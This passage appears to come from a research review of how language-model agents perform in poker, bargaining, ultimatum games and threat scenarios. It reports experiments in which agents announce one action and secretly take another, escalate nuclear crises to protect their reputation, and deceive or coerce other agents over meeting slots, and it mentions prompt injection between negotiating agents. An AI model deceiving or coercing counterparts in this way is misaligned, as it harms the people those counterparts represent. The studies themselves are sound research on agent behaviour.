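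Some of the losses came from models misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its hand wrong about 2 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 once called its hand worthless because it thought it held a king and a queen, when it had three fours.

Newer models and better instructions have reduced the losses. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, with an ordinary prompt, lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program. It lost 5.7 when software selected expert advice for each situation and narrowed the choice of actions. Slumbot, the program that won the 2018 computer poker championship, had lost 19.4. Li and colleagues think models already know the relevant concepts but often apply the wrong one.

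These losses don't measure exploitability, because the near-equilibrium program doesn't adapt to its opponent. It profits when a model makes a losing move, but not when the model makes a reasonable move too predictably. Provost and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always shows rock breaks even against an equilibrium opponent but loses every round to anyone who notices. They found this kind of predictability in GPT-5.3. Before the shared cards appeared, it re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did.

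Language models can rank very differently when they play each other. In Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues' *Game Arena* (2026), ten models played a total of 900,000 hands against each other, and three of them also faced the near-equilibrium program. The table shows big blinds won or lost per 100 hands.

| Model | Against the near-equilibrium program | Against nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
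| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 did worst of the three against the program and best against the other models. The two tests used different prompts and stack sizes, and Grok 4's high average also depended on which models it played. It won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands overall but won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

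A model may lose little by playing predictably in small games. *GENSTRAT* includes 27 games simple enough to solve exactly, and in these the five strongest models broke even against equilibrium play. They rarely randomised, but an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this, assuming the models' other moves were at equilibrium. In Foster's game, by contrast, counterparts could earn at least 16 percent more than their equilibrium payoff, so how much a player loses by not randomising depends heavily on the game.

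### Do correct reads become better play?

To exploit an opponent, a player has to notice a pattern in the opponent's play and respond to it. Dewey and colleagues read o3's reasoning in Liar's Poker and found that it didn't track earlier hands or look for habits it could exploit, and that it took bids as honest signals. *Game Arena* made the task easier by showing models both players' cards after every hand, with up to 100 hands of history. GPT-5.2 won the most and had a winning record against every opponent, but winnings alone don't show whether it adapted to its opponents or just played well.

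*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) scored seven models on how specifically their reasoning described opponents and how much they varied their play from one opponent to another. Grok 4 scored highest, but Claude Opus 4.6 won about four times as many chips. With only 1,000 hands, luck could easily explain the ranking by chips won.

In *GENSTRAT*, a language model judge scored 9,778 reasoning traces for how deeply they considered the opponent, the player's own cards and future moves. Deeper reasoning about cards correlated with higher winnings in games where private information mattered most, and deeper planning did so in games where later moves mattered most. Deeper reasoning about the opponent did not correlate with higher winnings, even in games where the choice of opponent mattered most. However, each match was a single deal against an anonymous opponent, so players had little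 chance to learn how their opponent played.

In one of these games, GPT-6 Astra analyzed the game correctly but still lost chips to a weak player, Llama-3.3-70B. Astra worked out that in equilibrium it should bluff with its worst card 9 times in 13. That was right against an opponent that plays the equilibrium, but Llama always called, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed.

Models can also fail to act on their own reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model that reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. Such contradictions don't seem to be the main problem for larger models. On a scale from 0 to 2, a judge model gave the reasoning model o4-mini about 1.9 for matching its actions to its reasoning and 1.6 to 1.7 for getting the facts right. The reasoning of o4-mini received the highest overall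 scores of the five models judged. Yet in the simpler of two poker games, it lost an average of 2.6 chips across match-ups with four traditional poker programs, while GPT-4.1-mini won an average of 14. Each match-up had only 100 games. Both models lost to the equilibrium-based programs in both games.

A more exact test compares a model's move with the best response to its own stated belief about the opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied this test to GPT-5.4 mini in simple repeated games. Switching to that best response would have raised the model's expected payoff in 8.5 percent of trials when each player had two actions, and in 28.1 percent when each had three. In those trials, the model's beliefs were good enough to support better play than it produced.

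Stronger models respond better to an opponent when they have an accurate description of its strategy. In another *GENSTRAT* experiment, models played against fixed computer programs, with or without a full description of the program's strategy. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and 1.02 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.71 to 1.01. Scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.53 either way.

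## Does reasoning win better terms in negotiation?

In negotiation, unlike in poker, both sides can gain, and they usually have to talk to reach a deal. An agent could use its reasoning to find terms that suit both sides, or to take more of the gain for itself. Only the second makes the agent harder to exploit, and a single score can easily mix the two.

### What counts as better terms?

Suppose a buyer would pay at most \$100 for a machine, and a seller would take no less than \$60. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off. Together they gain \$40, which economists call the joint surplus, and the price determines only how they divide it. But if fast delivery is worth an extra \$15 to the buyer and costs the seller only \$5, including it raises the surplus to \$50.

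| Outcome | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard delivery at \$70 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Standard delivery at \$90 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Fast delivery at \$95 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Standard delivery at \$105 | −5 | 45 | 40 |

The buyer can always walk away, so its security level is 0, and paying \$105 leaves it below that. Paying \$90 instead of \$70 transfers \$20 from the buyer to the seller. If the two then switch from \$90 to fast delivery at \$95, the buyer gains \$10 but the seller still takes most of the surplus, so the pair negotiates better but the buyer is no harder to exploit.

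### Reasoning on and off

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) had models play three games in English, German and Italian, each model with a copy of itself. In Deal or No Deal, two players attach different private values to a set of items. They exchange messages, then each secretly submits a list of the items it wants, and both get nothing if the lists conflict. In Clean Up, each player has a grid of objects that the other can't see, and they have to make the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, the players have private preferences and must agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon within a weight limit.

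Four of the models could run with reasoning on or off. The table lists their scores out of 100, averaged over the three languages. The score without reasoning comes first.

| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Air Balloon Survival | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 → 84 | 71 → 96 | 83 → 98 | 61.1 → 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 → 79 | 74 → 96 | 85 → 97 | 61.4 → 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 78 → 86 | 83 → 90 | 27 → 83 | 62.6 → 86.6 |
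| Nemotron Nano 9B | 7 → 11 | 16 → 24 | 10 → 11 | 10.8 → 15.2 |

GPT-5 cost almost four times as much to run with reasoning as without it. Hakimov and colleagues also compared two pairs of separately trained models, with opposite results. The thinking version of Qwen-3 scored 75 and the ordinary version 19, while a Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 15, down from 36 for the original. About a third of the retrained Llama's reasoning traces repeated the same step at least three times. Repetition doesn't always lead to a low score, since the thinking version of Qwen-3 repeated itself in 60 percent of its traces.

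Switching reasoning on produces large gains, but the scores measure how well the two players do as a pair. In half of the Deal or No Deal games, both players had instructions to maximize their combined score. In the other half, the measure was how much one player could still have gained without hurting the other. The balloon score falls when one player does much better than its partner. All the scores depend on how many games the models finish within the rules, so a model can improve just by formatting its messages correctly. That may explain why GPT-5 gained most in one game and Claude 4 in another.

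Players in the Ultimatum Game divide a fixed sum, so the game is better suited to showing who gets the larger share. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) used a version in which the proposer can make a new offer after a rejection, for up to five rounds. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. The agents either decided directly or followed one of four reasoning prompts. One was an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The other three were theory-of-mind prompts, in which the agent had to describe its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both.

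Across 2,700 games, Yadav and colleagues found that theory-of-mind prompts brought play closer to human norms than chain-of-thought prompting did. But when they reanalysed the data to allow for related games, most effects of the reasoning method disappeared, while the effects of telling agents to be greedy, fair or selfless largely remained. Playing closer to the norm also doesn't necessarily earn an agent more, since the norm for a selfless proposer was to keep no more than 30 percent. Both players in a game used the same reasoning method. Two of the six models, o3-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, reason internally whatever the prompt.

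In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied reasoning effort in a more complicated bargain. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity of goods and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each unit costs the seller 30, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Demand is uncertain, and only the buyer knows whether to expect it to be high or low. Both sides know each other's discount factor, which shrinks a player's profit with every round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a profit of 100 agreed in the third round counts as 81.

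Copies of GPT-5.2 negotiated with each other 240 times at each effort level and always reached a deal.

| Reasoning effort | Rounds to agreement | Possible surplus achieved | After discounting for delay | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More reasoning effort led to faster agreement, so the pair lost less to delay. Most of that improvement came between low and medium effort. The differences in undiscounted surplus and the buyer's share were small enough to be due to chance.

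These experiments link reasoning to better joint results and faster deals. None of the three studies shows that reasoning wins an agent a larger share, because none matched an agent that reasons against a copy that doesn't, with each playing both roles.

### Contracts that lose money

An agent that signs a losing contract falls below its security level. Liang and Xu counted such contracts when nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves. Every agent had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money.

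GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without reasoning, often broke this rule. At least one side lost money in 36.2 percent of deals between copies of GPT-4o-mini and in 20 percent of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 2.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older reasoning model, and at or near zero for the six newer reasoning models. In 109 of the 138 cases, a buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

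The two models without reasoning are also among the oldest in the study, so Liang and Xu don't treat reasoning as a separate cause. Varying GPT-5.2's reasoning effort can't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because that model signed no losing contracts at medium effort.

Reasoning may still help, because GPT-4o-mini's losses in the supply-chain game were probably mistakes in calculation, and written steps help with calculation. The buyer in that game has to work out its expected sales from a range of possible demand. GPT-4o-mini avoided losses in a study where it only had to compare a price with its stated limit. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models bargain over a single price with a simulated counterpart. In 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any agreement would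 have meant a loss, and GPT-4o-mini never agreed to one.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Negotiators who know the other side's priorities can concede points that matter less to them than to the other side, and ask for something valuable in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each had private weights setting how important each term was to it. In some conditions, one or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

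The table shows each side's average result on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is its ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, but there is no sign that it helped the seller. The seller's result fell by 0.044, which could be chance, and it failed more often to reach a deal.

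The models weren't ignoring the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract each agent's beliefs from its reasoning traces. By halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers had identified their counterpart's main priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. The problem was what the agents did next. For each new offer, the researchers checked whether it moved towards what the agent believed the counterpart wanted, and then measured what the agent gained on its own $K$ most important terms:

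$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the agent's weight on a term, positive if it wants a higher value, and $\Delta_k$ is the change in its offer on that term. For example, a seller might care most about a high price and a large down payment. If it cuts the price by 0.2 of the possible range and raises the down payment by 0.1, then $g = (-0.2+0.1)/2 = -0.05$. A skilled negotiator would make concessions mostly in offers where $g$ is positive. When these agents made a concession, $g$ was typically near zero or negative, and it was lowest for whichever side had extra information.

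Sellers made most of the concessions. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as those that didn't, with an average difference of less than \$1,000.

The final price correlated strongly with the first price that either side mentioned and only weakly with how much each side cared about price. This pattern, known as anchoring, could be easy for a counterpart to exploit by opening with an extreme price. But opening prices weren't randomized, so the correlation may overstate how much they affected the final price.

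Making the agents plan explicit trades didn't help either. When each had to name something to concede and something to demand before every offer, informed pairs failed to reach a deal 20 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent without the plan. The deals they reached were no more efficient. These results show that an agent can describe its counterpart correctly at length and still bargain badly, but they don't show what reasoning adds, because every agent in the study reasoned.

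Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in 13 models, most of them recent and all run at their highest available reasoning effort. The simulated counterpart had a hidden reservation price, and its urgency and aggressiveness varied. Because the researchers had programmed it, they could calculate the best strategy against it. They could also split each model's result into two factors: how often it closed deals that could benefit both sides, and how much of the surplus it took when it did.

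| Model | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Doubao closed more deals than any other model but took only about half of the surplus. GLM-5.1 came second overall despite walking away from some good deals, because it got more from those it closed. GPT-4o-mini earned less than a simple program that gave up 1 percent of its remaining bargaining room with each offer. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the counterpart, but its earnings were average.

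In another test, the researchers gave models better information and measured how much this closed the gap to the best strategy. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probability of each kind of counterpart closed 1 percent of the gap. Telling it the counterpart's actual reservation price, urgency and stance closed the rest. The same facts barely helped GPT-4o-mini. The car sellers had received a list of priorities, which doesn't reveal how far the buyer can be pushed, so a strong model that learned its counterpart's reservation price would be much more dangerous to negotiate against.

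### Offers in the Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, models differ widely in how much they offer. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to propose how to split sums ranging from \$10 to \$10,000, and separately to name the smallest share they would accept. The researchers varied whether each side was a person or an AI. The table averages over all these conditions.

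| Model | Average offer | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

In the ultimatum game, people offer slightly more than 40 percent on average. As a proposer, GPT-5 mini keeps far more than people do, but its low offers only work on responders like itself. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, note that people often reject offers below 20 percent. GPT-5 mini is also the easiest of the six models to exploit as a responder, since it would accept an offer of almost nothing. Li and Shirado found a similar weakness in Qwen3-30B, which would accept lower offers when it reasoned.

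The models that made the most generous offers often explained them as a way to avoid rejection. In one case, Mistral's explanation recommended keeping \$1 out of \$10 to make sure that the responder accepted, without weighing the risk of rejection against the money given up. Keeping \$5 would earn more on average as long as the responder accepted an even split more than one time in five.

These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Araujo and Uhlig had every model write a rationale before its number, so even the models without built-in reasoning did some. The models also differ in developer and size, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, not counting GPT-5 mini, whose size is unknown. A small change in the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 percent of \$10 when it played for itself, but about 20 percent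 when it was advising a person.

A proposer that thinks about the responder should offer more when the responder can refuse. Polachek and colleagues tested this by comparing offers in the Ultimatum Game with those in the Dictator Game, where the other player cannot refuse. They tested ten models on both games, at stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with 150 trials in each condition. Only five models offered more in the Ultimatum Game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the Dictator Game.

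DeepSeek-R1 came closest to what game theory predicts. It gave almost nothing in the Dictator Game and most often offered one rupee in the Ultimatum Game, after reasoning about how little it could offer without being refused. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out long before reasoning models, also offered more when refusal was possible. An agent evidently doesn't need long reasoning to adjust its offer in the right direction, and we can't tell from differences between models whether long reasoning helps.

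### Who gets the larger share?

When models from different developers bargain, how they split the surplus varies widely even if all of them reason. Liang and Xu paired Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max in their supply-chain game, and each model played both roles.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

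Qwen3-Max was by far the weakest seller. Gemini typically opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus, and in its reasoning it compared how much each side would lose from delay. GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering its costs, while Qwen3-Max made modest offers based on its own costs. These styles fit the results, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the styles may not explain the results.

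Among OpenAI's models, the stronger GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 mini as both buyer and seller. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52 percent of the surplus from a GPT-5 mini seller, while a GPT-5 mini buyer got 35 percent from a GPT-5.2 seller. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer before agreeing. Both models reason, so the gap reflects some other difference in ability or training.

The discount factors had a larger effect on the split than any of these differences. When each of the nine models played a copy of itself, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40 percent of the surplus on average, and a patient buyer facing an impatient seller got 71 percent. In equilibrium, these buyers would have gotten about 13 and 91 percent. The models therefore took less advantage of an impatient counterpart than they could have.

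An operator can exploit this by changing what the agent is told about its own patience. When the seller's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt set it to 0.9, and the buyer's agent relied on the same prompt. Schelling described a similar tactic, in which a negotiator sends an agent with visible instructions that are hard to change. The extra profit came from changing the stated discount factor, with no change in how much the model reasoned. It depended on the buyer's agent believing that number, which a real counterpart might not.

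*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the prompts and from chance. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of an apartment lease or a job offer. The lease and job negotiations involved several issues, so the agents could enlarge the surplus by trading concessions.

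Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score how much each prompt emphasized warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side. Warm agents reached more deals, and their counterparts rated them more highly. In the negotiations with several issues, they also earned more in total. But they earned less per deal than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more. Warmth therefore helped agents avoid breakdowns but led to slightly worse terms. That trade-off would be much worse against counterparts that nearly always agree anyway, as most of the newer models do.

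The competition provides weaker evidence on reasoning because entrants chose their own strategies, and those who asked for step-by-step reasoning may have written better prompts in other ways too. Vaccaro and colleagues name chain-of-thought prompting as one of two AI-specific strategies whose effectiveness traditional negotiation theory doesn't fully explain. The other is prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains text that the other mistakes for instructions. The winning entry combined AI-specific methods with the kind of preparation that negotiation courses teach.

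### Agents in real markets

Companies already use such agents for real transactions. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses Pactum's software to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and the second-hand marketplace Xianyu has an agent that bargains for individual sellers. They also describe *Project Deal*, a demonstration in which Anthropic employees had Claude agents trade their belongings, with no person involved in the negotiations. More capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones.

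That result agrees with those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and it suggests people with weaker agents may lose money to people with stronger ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because more capable models also differ in many other ways. It also involved only Claude models, and Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller show that a highly capable model can still do badly against models from other developers.

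Real procurement systems also have price limits, cost checks and human approval, which Liang and Xu deliberately left out. These safeguards could catch most of the loss-making contracts that GPT-4o-mini signed. They would help less with an agent that stays within its limits but concedes most of the surplus in every deal.

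## Do reasoning models give in to threats?

A target that refuses a threat may end up worse off than it started, while a negotiator who walks away from a bad offer just gains nothing. Few researchers have tested how language models decide whether to give in to a threat, and even fewer have compared models that reason first with models that don't.

For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 threat scenarios with GPT-4's help and put them to several models. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and another allowed only the answer. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its online directory. If he refuses, it will pay to spread damaging rumours about his business. The model has to recommend whether David should give in. The researchers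 collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how likely each model was to recommend giving in.

### Giving in to pointless threats

Each scenario also has a version in which the threat is pointless. For example, someone threatens to spend \$100 baking pineapple pizzas unless a business suspends its advertising campaign. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

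An agent that gives in to pointless threats is very easy to exploit, because a counterpart doesn't need any way to hurt it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models learn this behavior from their training text. A person in a story who demands \$100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread probably has some reason to think the threat will work, so a model that has learned to predict such stories may expect the target to pay. The researchers say it is unclear whether refusing every threat is a reasonable strategy.

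Neither habit suited the experiment, so the researchers rewrote the prompts. The new prompts told models to maximize the user's expected utility, ignore threats that were silly or not credible, and always give in to highly effective ones. In the examples they included, a manufacturer should ignore a protester who threatens to stop watering their own houseplants, and a parent who can afford it should pay a kidnapper \$50,000.

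These instructions make it hard to learn much from how often the models gave in. A difference in results between the two prompts could show that reasoning helps a model apply a rule about threats, but not whether the model would choose that rule itself. The rule also leaves out reputation, which can't matter in these scenarios because no threatener chooses its target. The early trials are better evidence of what models do by default, but Oesterheld and colleagues describe them only briefly and don't say whether reasoning made either habit more common.

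### Giving an agent something else to protect

The main purpose of the experiment was to test surrogate goals, which make threats less harmful without making the agent refuse more often. An operator gives the agent an extra goal so that counterparts can threaten that goal instead of something the operator cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend \$100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob could make his agent care just as much about stopping the rival from burning \$100 of its own money. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

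In the threat from earlier in the report, the target loses 40 if the agent concedes and 100 if the threatener punishes it. If the agent refuses half the time and the threatener always follows through, the target loses 70 on average. With a surrogate goal, it would lose only 20 on average, all from the times when the agent concedes. The threatener would do as well as before. But the agent would be just as easy to extort, because it would hand over the asset equally often.

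Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes these as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off. A surrogate goal doesn't change what anyone demands, so it avoids the clash of hasty commitments that Kokotajlo worries about.

The arrangement works only if the threatener believes that the agent really cares about the burning money. Reasoning could interfere, since a model that understands the arrangement can see that burning the rival's money won't hurt Bob. The model may then refuse more often, which would give the rival reason to go back to threatening Bob's business. Schelling's buyer used a bet to prevent this kind of reconsideration. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to prevent it by controlling what the model knows when it decides.

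Their method splits the task into three separate conversations:

1. The model checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the message as the ordinary threat that the counterpart would otherwise have made.
3. The model decides how to respond to the rewritten threat, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. Any amount of reasoning in the third step leaves this unchanged, because the model has no information that the threat is harmless.

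The researchers compared the three-step method with explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt, and with fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). They also tried fine-tuning a model just for the rewriting step. The model's answers to the two kinds of threat were most similar when it was fine-tuned to respond directly, and nearly as similar with the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so the three-step method produced usable answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

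A surrogate goal should also affect an agent's behavior only when someone makes a threat. Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an art project that burns banknotes. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning without anyone having made a threat. Here they do report a difference between reasoning and answering at once. With the simple prompt, the surrogate goal shifted models' choices by a little over 5 percentage points when they reasoned and by more than 10 when they didn't. The three-step method shifted them by 1 to 5 points, depending on the model. Reasoning seems to have helped models recognize when the surrogate goal didn't apply, which is useful but different from resisting a threat.

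The results are partly out of date, since the models include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. These models reason only by writing out steps when a prompt asks them to. A current reasoning model might dismiss the pineapple pizzas at once, and it might also be better at working out that a surrogate threat is harmless. The case for hiding the original threat would then be stronger than it was for the models tested.

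### Nuclear crises in which nobody conceded

In a repeated crisis, unlike a scripted scenario, a counterpart can learn how an agent responds to pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

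On every turn, each model first writes an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and privately chooses an action, which doesn't have to match the announcement. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words. Each action has a score that the models can't see. Complete surrender scores −95, returning to the starting position scores 0, and all-out nuclear war scores 1,000. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that makes them more extreme than the model intended.

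Nuclear pressure usually did not make opponents back off. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. After actions at or above tactical nuclear use, the rate was 18 percent. Payne reports that counter-escalation was the typical response, though the other 75 percent also includes opponents that stayed at the same level. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated after conventional moves.

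Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating move the models made was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of their decisions. When they de-escalated, they reduced the level of violence without giving anything up.

Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Some of the models' reasoning fits the second explanation. In one game, Claude wrote that it was in an extremely dangerous spiral, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, arguing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve."

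But the rules of the game also discourage concessions. Each turn, territory moves towards the side that chose the more escalatory action, and a bigger gap between the two actions moves more territory. A player that makes a small concession therefore loses more ground that turn than one that returns to the starting position. A side wins outright once its lead reaches 5 points. Both sides lose military strength in heavy fighting, but one of them still wins, whereas in a real nuclear war both could lose everything. Conceding would help a player only if it led the opponent to ease off later. A model could avoid concessions throughout simply because it understood how to win.

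The prompts also discourage concession. They describe one leader as keenly aware of the need to project strength, and the other as an unpredictable figure who has staked his reputation on challenging the established order. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the roles don't explain the differences between models, but they may still have made all three models less willing to concede.

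The games reveal more about what happens to an agent known for restraint. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint, and then did. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every time. Its written reasoning often described the problem correctly. In one game, it wrote that Claude probably interpreted restraint as weakness, but it continued to show restraint. GPT-5.2 made no formal concessions in these games, but its opponents could take territory from it by escalating further than it would.

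When the scenario set a deadline, opponents that relied on this reputation often lost. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it hadn't carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the change. Still, the change is consistent with the calculation that a player certain to lose on the last turn has little to gain from restraint, whatever it did before.

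Claude, by contrast, did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when it chose an action at the low end of the scale. When it chose a mid-level action, it had announced something milder 70 percent of the time. Opponents could see this record but didn't adapt to it. As in the negotiation studies, models that had the right information, and even described it correctly, didn't reliably make better moves.

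None of this shows what reasoning contributed. Every model had to write its assessment and forecast before it acted, so no model responded to threats without reasoning.

### Threats over a meeting time

Some researchers have studied whether models make threats rather than whether they yield to them. *Coercion and Deception in AI to AI Management* describes a benchmark in which a model needs a piece of work from a colleague that always politely declines. The benchmark scores how much pressure the model applies. It can't show when an agent would give in, because the colleague follows a script.

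In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two language model agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers instructed one agent, the attacker, to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools to penalize the other agent, the target, so it could carry out its threats. Six attackers faced three targets: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

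When instructed to negotiate fairly, the attacker got its preferred slot in only 2.7 percent of runs. The table shows the results for the other instructions. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of completed deals that favored the attacker.

| Attacker's instruction | Got its preferred slot | No deal | Preferred slot, among deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 56% |
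| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 80% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 97% |

With coercion, nearly every negotiation ended in either complete success for the attacker or no meeting. The 44.7 percent that ended with no meeting is an upper bound, because some might have reached a deal with more time. Negotiations with coercion stopped after eight turns, while the others could last for 12.

Whether an attacker gained from coercion depended on what it could have got without it. Smith and colleagues gave the attacker 1 point for its preferred slot, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing for a costly slot or no deal. An attacker that could get an acceptable slot by negotiating fairly would therefore gain from coercion only if it won its preferred slot more than half the time. Coercive attackers won it 53.5 percent of the time, so the gain was small. In seven of the 18 pairings, the instruction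 to coerce lowered the attacker's average score. Deception raised the average score by almost 0.3 points overall and didn't significantly lower it in any pairing.

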